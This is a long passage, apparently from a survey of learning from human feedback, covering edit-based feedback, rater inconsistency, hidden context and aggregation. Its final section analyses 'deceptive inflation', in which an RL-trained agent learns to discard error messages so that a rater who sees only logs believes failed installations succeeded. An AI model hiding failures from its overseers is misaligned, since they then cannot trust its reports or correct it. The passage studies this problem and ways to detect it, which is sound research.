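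*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a variant in which the model reads a critique and writes a second answer, which becomes a training target for the original prompt. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) first trains the model to revise its own answers, then produces token-level targets from right-or-wrong rewards alone. Two models gained about ten points over their starting versions, most of it from the revision training. The grader still supplied at most one bit per answer, and the remaining detail came from what the model already knew about fixing mistakes. A dense training signal therefore does not guarantee that the rater contributed much information.

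### Learning from edits

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes corrections, such as edits, from demonstrations because corrections start from a particular attempt. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that people generally combine corrections with other kinds of feedback. A single edit can also serve as several kinds of feedback. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) use the edited text as a demonstration and as the winner in a preference pair. They also measure how much text the user changed and train the model to need less editing.

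Each of these three uses can go wrong. Suppose a user fixes the even-length bug in the median function but leaves a misleading comment in place because removing it isn't worth the trouble. Training on the edit as a demonstration teaches the model to write the misleading comment as well as the correction. Treating the edit as a preference assumes only that the new version is better than the old one, so features the two versions share get little or no credit. The size of the edit is a poor guide to how serious a flaw was, since fixing the bug may change a dozen characters while deleting a harmless comment changes fifty.

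Misra and colleagues proved that none of the three is best for every kind of user and dataset. They therefore train a separate policy with each method, plus one that combines the demonstration and preference losses. During use, the system gradually favours the policy whose responses need the least editing. In tests on two writing domains, this did better than relying on any one kind of feedback. However, the users were simulated and always edited according to a hidden preference, so their edits were more consistent than those of real people.

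### Comparisons at nearly equal rater time

Richer feedback often takes longer to give, so a fair test has to hold raters' time roughly constant. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Annotators read pairs of long responses, marked the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better response. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. Annotators apparently spent most of their time reading the responses, and explaining their views added little to it.

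The original model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, producing a chain of versions. The researchers trained models on pairs of versions from this chain, had people compare the models' answers, and converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess.

| Preference pairs used in training | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| The annotators' choices between two responses | 1465 |
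| Original response and a version with one passage fixed | 1525 |
| Original response and the complete rewrite | 1612 |
| Every two neighbouring versions in the chain | 1634 |

The full chain rated 169 points above the annotators' choices, which means that judges would prefer its answer about 73% of the time. When the researchers cut the chain's data from 1,303 pairs to 277, the number available to the other methods, its rating fell by only 14 points, so the content of the pairs evidently contributed more to the gap than their number.

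The result is promising but uncertain. It comes from 263 human comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. Unlike the model trained on choices, the models trained on rewrites had first been fine-tuned on the finished rewrites. That fine-tuning achieved nothing by itself, but it may have helped the later training.

CH-Wang and colleagues point out that writing edits is mentally demanding for people and hard to do at scale, but it could still save time. At 419 seconds each, the ten comparisons for the house style would take about 70 minutes, so an edit that showed all ten rules would be faster even if it took an hour. This estimate ignores any repeated comparisons or edits the company might need to be sure of the rules.

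The form of the feedback also affects which faults people report. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compares written comments on AI-built websites with critiques inferred from watching people use the sites. For one model, the inferred critiques led to 365 added lines of code and the written comments to 188. The inferred critiques focused on search and its results, while the written comments more often concerned filters and the shopping cart. These figures don't account for people's time, and more code doesn't necessarily make a better website.

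### When denser feedback teaches the wrong things

If only the density of feedback mattered, two signals that both cover every token should work about equally well. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on 282 mathematics problems under three conditions. Two used self-distillation. In the first, the model re-read its attempt alongside a reference solution. In the second, it had a critique from a larger model, which copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the faulty ones. The third condition used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward.

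The best average accuracy on test problems was 19.7% with the sparse binary reward. The dense signals did better, at 30.6% with the reference solution and 35.8% with the critique. But training on the reference solution lowered the probability of nearly every token in an attempt, even when the whole attempt was correct, because the reference solution used a different approach. A critique containing only "This step is correct" had a similar effect. The critic had to repeat correct steps in the model's own words to keep their probability from falling.

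There were only 30 test problems, with 12 attempts at each, so the critique's lead over the reference solution is 19 answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best result during training, which tends to make every method look better than it is. The token-by-token signals still make their explanation plausible. *Projected Distillation* (2026) tests a related idea by training separate models on corrections that were all accurate but differed in how much of the original attempt they rewrote. It attributes the worse results from larger rewrites to their distance from what the model would have written.

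Dense feedback can also pass on a rater's incidental habits more quickly. When people compare responses, their taste in words affects training only if it changes their choices. The 52.4% preference for abstracts with words like "delve" was so slight that distinguishing it reliably from chance takes about 1,700 comparisons. A rater who writes "delve" in an edit puts the word into the training data, and training the model to imitate the edit makes the word more likely from the first update. The demonstration loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the edited response, so if the response has 200 tokens and the rater corrected ten, 190 of the terms come from tokens outside the correction.

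Detailed feedback may also tie the model to the rater's way of working. If a rater corrects the median function by rewriting it to sort the list first, the model learns to sort as well as to return the right answer for lists of even length. A test suite gives only a pass or a fail, but it accepts any function that returns the right number, including one that uses a faster method the rater has never seen.

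## What inconsistent raters do to learning

Two pharmacists compare two answers about drug interactions, one written as a list and the other as a paragraph, and disagree about which is better. One of them may have misread a sentence and would choose differently on a second look. One may be tired after four hours of rating and have stopped checking the doses. Or they may want different things from an answer, in which case they will disagree again if they repeat the comparison.

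The three kinds of inconsistency look the same in preference data but affect training differently. Random slips average out as labels accumulate, but a change that pushes many raters in the same direction does not. When raters have lasting differences, the reward model learns a compromise that depends on how the training loss combines their labels.

### Random slips

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability ε. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

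a = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

Developers can measure a without knowing any right answers, and rearranging gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1.

Now let n raters judge the same pair and take the majority verdict. On average a share 1 − ε of the votes will be right, so the majority can be wrong only if the actual share falls short of this by at least ½ − ε. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent votes can stray from its expected value, puts the chance of that at no more than exp(−2n(½ − ε)²). To keep the chance below δ, it is enough to have

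n = 2 ln(1/δ) / (2a − 1)

With δ at 0.05, the inequality gives about 6 labels for perfect raters and about 13 for raters who agree 73% of the time, each of whom is wrong 16% of the time. These totals are overestimates. One label from a perfect rater is enough, and an exact calculation shows that the majority of five labels at 73% agreement is wrong only 3% of the time. The factor 2a − 1 is more useful than the totals. Slips shrink the visible effect of a preference by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so detecting a small effect takes roughly 1/(2a − 1) times as many labels, or 2.2 times as many at 73% agreement.

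That level of agreement is typical of older preference data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, reports that its raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Agreement can be much lower. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that 50 people recruited online matched the existing labels on pairs from Anthropic's public preference data 56.1% of the time. Agreement can also be almost perfect, as in *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, where people marked factual items as pass or fail, such as whether a computed value was within tolerance.

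| Raters | Agreement | Implied error rate | Labels from the formula, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | 72% | 17% | 14 |
| InstructGPT, training raters | 72.6% | 16% | 13 |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 77.3% | 13% | 11 |
| Wu's participants against existing labels | 56.1% | 33% | 49 |
| *MKA*, pass-or-fail items | 99.8% | 0.1% | 6 |

Some published figures don't fit the formula. *GDPval* (2025), which has experts compare AI and human work products, reports 70.8% agreement between experts, but its measure gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other doesn't. Ties can greatly affect agreement rates. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. If the interface had forced a choice, people would probably have chosen at random in many of the cases they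 called ties.

Random guessing could explain the usual 72% agreement between raters. If raters always agreed on 44% of pairs and guessed on the other 56%, where the two answers were equally good, they would agree 72% of the time, and extra votes on the guessed pairs would be useless. But in the summarisation project, taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers' own verdicts from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have stayed at 72% if guessing explained all the disagreement, and would have risen to 78% if raters and researchers made independent mistakes at the same rate.

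That is a good fit, but it doesn't show that the minority votes were mistakes. If 83% of people truly preferred one summary in each pair and the rest truly preferred the other, the predicted figures would be the same.

### Experiments with reversed labels

Researchers can measure the effect of rater slips by reversing labels on purpose. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler treated a large reward model's verdicts as correct, corrupted a chosen share of them, and used the resulting labels to train smaller models with DPO. They measured how often the trained model's output beat the original model's.

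When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong. The factor (1 − 2ε)² predicts this pattern. Going from 20% to 30% errors cuts the effective number of labels by a little more than half, while going from 40% to 45% cuts it by three-quarters. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites the experiment for the claim that 10% more reversed labels can reduce performance by 30%, but a loss that large appeared only near the top of the range of error rates.

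Reward models can look unaffected by such errors. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reversing 30% of the labels barely changed how often reward models picked the right response. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and reversing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by 0.9 points. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one.

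Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and randomly reversing fewer than half of the verdicts doesn't change which response the majority favours. If raters choose lists 65% of the time and 30% of their verdicts are reversed, lists still win 56% of comparisons. The score gap shrinks from 0.62 to 0.24 but still favours lists. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that uses lists half the time, ideal training still produces lists in 92% of answers. Random errors slow the learning of a habit but do little to prevent it once there is enough data.

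The harm depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps or the 30% with the narrowest. The reward signal stayed largely intact when the clear cases were reversed but was nearly destroyed when the close ones were, which is consistent with close comparisons carrying the most information. Gao and colleagues had found that three patterns of error did similar harm at the same overall rate, including one that concentrated errors on close pairs. But in their method the right label was always more likely than the wrong one, whereas Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which is closer to a mistake all raters share than to random slips.

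When half of all labels are reversed, they contain no information about quality. A reward model that Wu trained on such labels still gave scores that correlated with length (0.39). When Wu used it to pick the best of up to 64 responses, its picks were no better than random ones, although their scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. A reward model can therefore favor long answers even when no rater has expressed that preference.

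### When inconsistency is informative

Some inconsistency is useful because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the only evidence for the size of a score gap is how often raters choose the weaker response. If they prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the gaps are 0.41 and 2.20, so the second is more than five times as wide. A perfectly consistent rater would choose A over B and B over C every time, whether the differences were small or large, so the choices would show the order of the three responses but not the size of the gaps.

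Perfect consistency also causes a problem, because when a pair always gets the same verdict, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, and no finite gap fits best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) handles this by adding a small penalty on large scores. The developer's choice of penalty strength then determines how wide the gap becomes. In DPO, unanimous choices can likewise keep pushing the policy away from the reference model.

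Reversals are informative in this way only if they happen more often on close pairs. If raters slipped 16% of the time on every pair, however close, every gap would come out at about 1.66. There is some evidence that closeness matters. In the summarisation project, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the hardest comparisons and least proficient raters to about 85% for the easiest and most proficient. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 17 of the 29 cases where their original preference was slight, and in 34 of the other 46. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be chance in a sample this small.

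In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversing 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback more than halved the reward model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and how often it was right. The model had been overconfident, and the errors made it less so. But uniform errors pull every preference towards 50%, so unlike raters' natural hesitation, they don't indicate which preferences deserve more confidence than others.

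### The same rater on another day

The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched 68% of the time overall. Such repeats make it possible to separate instability within raters from differences between them. Let p be the probability that a particular rater chooses the first response in a pair. If repeated choices are independent, then

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 · Var(p)

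where Var(p) is the variance of p across raters. Suppose every rater chooses the first response with probability 0.84. Raters then agree with themselves 73% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. If 84% of raters always choose the first response and the rest always choose the second, agreement between raters is still 73%, but each rater agrees with themselves every time. A dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish these two cases.

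In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One person gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In it, a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. In PRISM, one of the two datasets they studied, a person's two scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases.

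Of those 136 cases, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and response from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of them as non-attitudes, a term from opinion research for answers that people give without having an opinion. They classified another 32% as preferences formed on the spot, such as ratings of a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater focused on. The researchers had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the percentages don't apply to ratings in general.

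Inconsistent raters sometimes lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. A ceiling effect may explain part of this difference, since a person who marks nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that averaging over raters can make harmful content look safer, but they leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

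Wu's 50 participants also gave reasons for some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests that many of the choices were weakly held, although people who forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked might still pick the same one again. The result is also a reason to be careful about treating raters' written explanations as evidence of why they chose a response.

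Changes that go back and forth average out like slips, but a lasting change in one direction is a bigger problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that fatigue and repeated exposure to distressing material make raters favour replies that validate a person's feelings at once and delay any advice. If so, a rater's preference for such replies should grow with cumulative exposure. Models trained on the ratings should show the pattern most strongly on prompts about distress or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral questions. Raters who work under the same conditions should shift together, for example after a sudden rise in sensitive material. Stable ratings over time, after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, would weaken the hypothesis.

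Shared conditions would also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and verdicts within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels then give an average about as precise as one from 48 independent raters. The correlation makes a shift in the average harder to measure, though it doesn't create or enlarge one.

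Their paper proposes a framework for an audit and reports no measured effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people who rank chatbot answers. Testing the prediction about individual exposure requires data that only companies and their contractors have. The summarisation project included a basic check for drift. Most batches contained comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, and the researchers tracked how often raters preferred each source. The rate stayed roughly constant. This is mild evidence against drift in general, but comparing summaries of Reddit posts is a poor test of how distressing conversations affect raters.

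### Raters who want different things

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's verdict but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The numbers below are made up to show how a mild majority preference can prevail.

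| Students | Share of raters | Value of an answer that mentions the grant | Value of an answer that omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Low-income | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| Average | | 4 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant is, on average, five times as valuable as omitting it. But each student casts one vote per comparison, so the answer that omits it wins 80% of the time, and the reward model scores it 1.39 points higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would almost never mention the grant. The reward model fits the 80% as though a typical rater moderately preferred the shorter answer, though none in the example does.

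More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income students, omitting it would be better on average (0.8 against 0.4), yet every student would vote as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, however many there are.

They also identify what the reward model learns instead. When there are several responses and raters compare every pair equally often, the scores rank responses by their Borda count,

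BC(a) = average over all responses b of P(a preferred to b)

At the best fit, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each response matches the actual one, apart from a small adjustment for the penalty on large scores. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. The Borda count is also an old voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival ranked below them.

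Suppose 60% of raters rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last. The other 40% want detail and rank medium first, long second and short last. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The medium answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the long one every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores the medium answer highest, although most raters prefer the short one. Without the long answer, the short one would have scored highest. Which response scores highest can therefore depend on which other responses raters saw.

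A compromise like the medium answer may be what a developer wants, and ignoring how strongly raters feel stops a few people with extreme preferences from dominating. But this kind of voting system also rewards misreporting. A rater who wants the short answer to win could claim to prefer the long answer to the medium one, which lowers the medium answer's average.

The instructions given to raters can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's public preference data, some raters judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25.1% for one trained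 on both.

They then trained reward models to predict a spread of possible scores for each response. Without information about the raters' instructions, these models explained a smaller share of the variation in scores on the combined data than on either part alone, which showed that relevant information was missing. Ranking responses by the low end of the spread reduced how often one model preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A wide spread shows that raters' judgments conflict, but not why. Reward models with a variable for each rater also learn who holds which preference.

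### How much disagreement is carelessness?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets in which several people had compared each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving aside pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned at least one cause to each.

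| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than three-quarters of disagreements involved style, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. For example, when one prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Two attentive people can also differ on how much an error matters, so even the last row doesn't measure careless rating.

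Reward models trained on the data usually preferred one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training on every vote instead of the majority verdict didn't solve this. A policy trained with these reward models would learn to take one side on questions that divided its raters.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) also attributes disagreement among mental-health experts to the frameworks and norms they apply. But in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' table, researchers inferred the causes from the text rather than getting them from the raters, and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately. A disagreement about length could reflect a difference in taste, or it could come from two raters without settled views, who would each choose differently next week. Ghafouri and colleagues raise this objection to treating disagreement as a sign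 of diverse values, and only repeated ratings can answer it. Even repeated ratings can't reveal a difference in interpretation, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "supportive" will both look perfectly consistent. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) therefore sorts disagreement by its source (the material, the task or the rater) and by whether it is systematic or random.

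The cause matters when developers clean their data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels made it better. The summarisation project found that low-confidence labels were still worth including, and that removing the raters who agreed least with others didn't help. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data still contradicted 26% of the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had contradicted it both before and after that training. Some of those labels are probably mistakes. Others may record a view that neither model reflects, and a filter based on the models' judgments would remove them too.

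### Consistent and wrong

The formula for agreement gives 90.5% both when ε is 0.05, where raters are nearly always right, and when ε is 0.95, where they nearly always make the same mistake. A reward model learns both patterns equally quickly.

In the earlier example, reviewers chose between a commented median function with a bug and a correct one without comments. If 95% of them miss the bug and choose the commented program, the formula gives about 7 as the number of labels needed to establish that preference. If they run the code and 84% choose the correct program, the number is 13. The model would therefore learn the mistake from little more than half as many labels. Adding reviewers who also miss the bug would only make the wrong majority more certain. Missing evidence can mislead a whole panel in this way even when none of its members is careless.

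Developers often raise agreement by teaching raters a common standard. Researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other about 73% of the time overall, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also lead raters to adopt the same convention. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Given the same pair of responses, a rater who followed both sets of instructions could prefer one response during training and the other during evaluation.

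Automated graders are often more consistent than people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for people. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model was more repeatable than human annotators when judging research papers, but warns that the model may repeat the same bias each time. A policy can learn a consistent grader's conventions from fewer labels, whether or not those conventions are good.

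Software can be the most consistent source of error. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings that went unnoticed for months until people inspected the data by hand. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

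## When the learner must account for what the rater believes

Reviewers who can't run code will keep approving a broken median function, however many of them a company hires. Their ratings still contain information about what they want, because they want a working program and believe they are looking at one. To learn what they want, the learning procedure has to treat each rating as a response to what the rater believed had happened. There is one case in which it can ignore beliefs.

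### When the rater sees everything

Suppose an agent, a model that acts over several steps, installs software on a user's computer. The full record of what happened is a state sequence, and its return, G, is its value to the rater. If the rater sees two sequences, s and s′, in full and chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability of preferring s is σ(G(s) − G(s′)).

Each choice rate therefore corresponds to exactly one gap in return. If the rater prefers the first of three sequences to the second 88% of the time, and the second to the third 73% of the time, the sequences' returns must be 3, 1 and 0, or those numbers with the same constant added to each.

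With unlimited comparisons, a fully informed rater's choices determine the return of every sequence up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues proved the general result in 2023, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from it. The choices may not determine how much each step contributed to a sequence's return, but the best policy depends only on the returns.

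Here, raters reward exactly what they want, so a policy that learns their conventions but not the reasons for them will still produce what they want.

### When the rater sees only a log

Lang and colleagues then consider a rater who sees only part of what happened. In a simplified version of their main example, the rater reads a log of the installation. A successful installation prints nothing, and a failed one prints an error message unless the agent has told the computer to discard them. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth −1, even if the agent hides the failure. When nothing is printed, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded.

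The belief matrix B records what the rater infers from each observation:

| What the rater sees | Success | Visible failure | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent log | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Error message | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each row by the returns (1, −1, −1) and adding up gives B·G, the return the rater expects after each observation:

silent log: 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−1) = 0.6

error message: 1 · (−1) = −1

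The observed return of a sequence, G_obs, is the value of B·G for the log that the sequence produces. A hidden failure therefore has an observed return of 0.6 and a visible one −1, though the true return of both is −1. So the rater prefers the hidden failure 83% of the time. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of a hidden failure relative to a visible one by exp(16), or about nine million.

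This can happen even when the rater is careful and well informed. Suppose that when the ratings take place, the agent succeeds in 50% of installations and hides a quarter of its failures, which is 12.5% of installations. Then 80% of silent logs are successes. The rater's belief is exactly right, and the average silent log is worth 0.6. But each hidden failure also gets 0.6. As training makes hiding more common, the true average falls towards zero, while the reward model fitted to the old ratings still gives 0.6.

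Lang and colleagues note that the average observed return would equal the true average return if the rater knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic. The raters here lack information about the world, which is a different problem from disagreement between raters, where the algorithm lacks information about the people.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

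A rater can overestimate or underestimate a sequence:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

In the example, the rater overestimates a hidden failure by 1.6 and underestimates a success by 0.4. Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average observed return. Lang and colleagues define two faults that a policy can have relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimate is higher and J_obs is higher.
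- Overjustification means that the average underestimate is lower but J is lower too. The policy pays a real cost to look as good as it is, like a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next step.

They prove that RLHF produces at least one of these faults if the log is fully determined by what happened, the rater chooses according to expected return, and comparisons are unlimited. The trained policy must also have the highest observed return and the reference policy the highest true return, with neither being best on the other measure.

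For any policy, J_obs equals J plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the reference policy but a lower J, so either its average overestimate is higher or its average underestimate is lower. A higher overestimate together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimate together with a lower J is overjustification.

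In the simplified example, hiding failures counts as deceptive inflation by definition, but the theorem's condition about true return isn't met because hiding a failure doesn't lower the true return. Suppose instead that a hidden failure is worth −2, because the user goes on to build on a broken installation. The rater now values a silent log at 0.4, still well above the −1 for a visible failure. For an agent that succeeds half the time, hiding every failure lowers the average true return from 0 to −0.5 and raises the observed return from −0.3 to 0.4.

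The definition of deceptive inflation includes only the rater's errors and the policy's scores, so it doesn't require intent, despite its name. A policy that routinely discards error messages meets it without representing the rater at all. Having the policy model the rater's perspective wouldn't solve the problem, because a network that represented what the rater can't see would be better equipped to raise J_obs, which is what training rewards. The same analysis applies to DPO, because its implicit reward also comes from the rater's choices.

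### Too much trust and too much suspicion

Lang and colleagues work through two fuller examples. In the first, the agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation always appears in the log, so if CUDA is missing from the log, the agent either stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failed CUDA installation. Success adds 10 to the return, a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden one subtracts 6.

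If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent should try to install it and leave any errors visible. But RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors unless the rater, on seeing no mention of CUDA, believes the probability of a hidden failure is above five-sixths. A rater who thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or stopped without trying puts that probability at only one-half, so RLHF still teaches the agent to hide errors.

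Suspicion can also do harm by causing overjustification, in which the agent accepts a lower return so that the rater can see it hid nothing. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence about CUDA means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt the installation with errors visible, for an average return of −2.5.

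In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log shows only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, which the rater finds annoying. With a trusting rater, the trained agent skips NumPy and is credited with installing it anyway. It does install NumPy when the rater is distrustful, but it also turns on detailed logging.

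### What a learner gains from knowing B

If the designers know B, they can include it in the reward model's loss. For a comparison in which the rater preferred log o_w to log o_l, the loss becomes

−log σ( (B·G_θ)(o_w) − (B·G_θ)(o_l) )

where G_θ is the return the reward model is learning. The loss no longer assumes that a silent log is evidence about the particular sequence behind it. It assumes only that the rater's choice reflects an average over the sequences they thought possible.

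This can still leave more than one answer. In the simplified example, the choices show only that a silent log is worth 1.6 more than an error message to the rater. If we set a visible failure at −1, then

0.8 · G(success) + 0.2 · G(hidden failure) = 0.6

The true values, 1 for success and −1 for a hidden failure, satisfy this equation. So do 0.5 and 1, which would make hiding a failure better than succeeding. A rater with those values would make the same choices, so further comparisons of logs can't rule them out. If the learner also knows that hiding a failure doesn't change its value, it can infer that both kinds of failure are worth −1 and success is worth 1.

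Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity and write it as

ker B ∩ im Γ

The first part, the kernel of B, contains every change to the returns that leaves B·G the same. The second, the image of Γ, contains every return function produced by adding up rewards for separate states. If the zero function is the only one in both, the rater's choices determine the return up to a constant.

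The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example. The learner can work out what stopping after Python is worth from comparisons of other, unambiguous logs. Suppose the rater thinks a log that is silent about NumPy means a successful installation with probability 0.9, and values that log at 4.5 more than stopping after Python. The learner can divide 4.5 by 0.9 and conclude that NumPy is worth 5.

The CUDA example remains ambiguous because a log that reports a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent turned off error messages beforehand. The rater's choices therefore determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A return function that gives an enormous value to success with error messages turned off fits the data, and a policy trained on it would hide errors.

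Random noise in what raters see can be easier to deal with than concealment. Lang and colleagues show that the rater's choices still determine the return if different sequences produce linearly independent distributions of noisy observations and the rater updates correctly from a starting belief that rules nothing out.

They tested the method with simulated raters in four settings. The table shows what the agent learned to do after installing the first package. The numbers in brackets, calculated from the payoffs, are average true returns relative to stopping there.

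| Setting | Best action | Standard RLHF | RLHF with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs 50% of the time, rater 50% sure silence means a hidden failure | Install, errors visible (+2.5) | Install, errors hidden (+2.0) | Install, errors hidden (+2.0) |
| CUDA installs 10% of the time, rater 90% sure silence means a hidden failure | Stop (0) | Install, errors visible (−3.5) | Stop (0) |
| NumPy installs 50% of the time, rater 90% sure silence means success | Install, default log (+2.0) | Stop (0) | Install, default log (+2.0) |
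| NumPy installs 50% of the time, rater 10% sure silence means success | Install, default log (+2.0) | Install, detailed log (+1.5) | Install, default log (+2.0) |

Using B gave the best policy in three of the four settings. The theory predicts a remaining ambiguity in both CUDA settings, so the researchers attribute their success in the second to luck. In another example, they show that some return functions consistent with the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the rater's beliefs would. In these small demonstrations, the learner received the exact belief matrix and choice probabilities.

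The improvement came entirely from B, which the researchers had written into the learning procedure. The reward model was a short list of numbers, one for each state, and the policy was a choice of action in each state, so neither could hold a belief about a rater. A learning procedure may need to account for raters' beliefs to infer what the raters want, but that isn't evidence that a network trained on their feedback holds beliefs about them.

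### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid, simple or insecure, since people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of computer states. The true return is the sum of the features a program really has, each multiplied by how much the rater values it. The rater's score is the same sum over the features the rater believes the program has.

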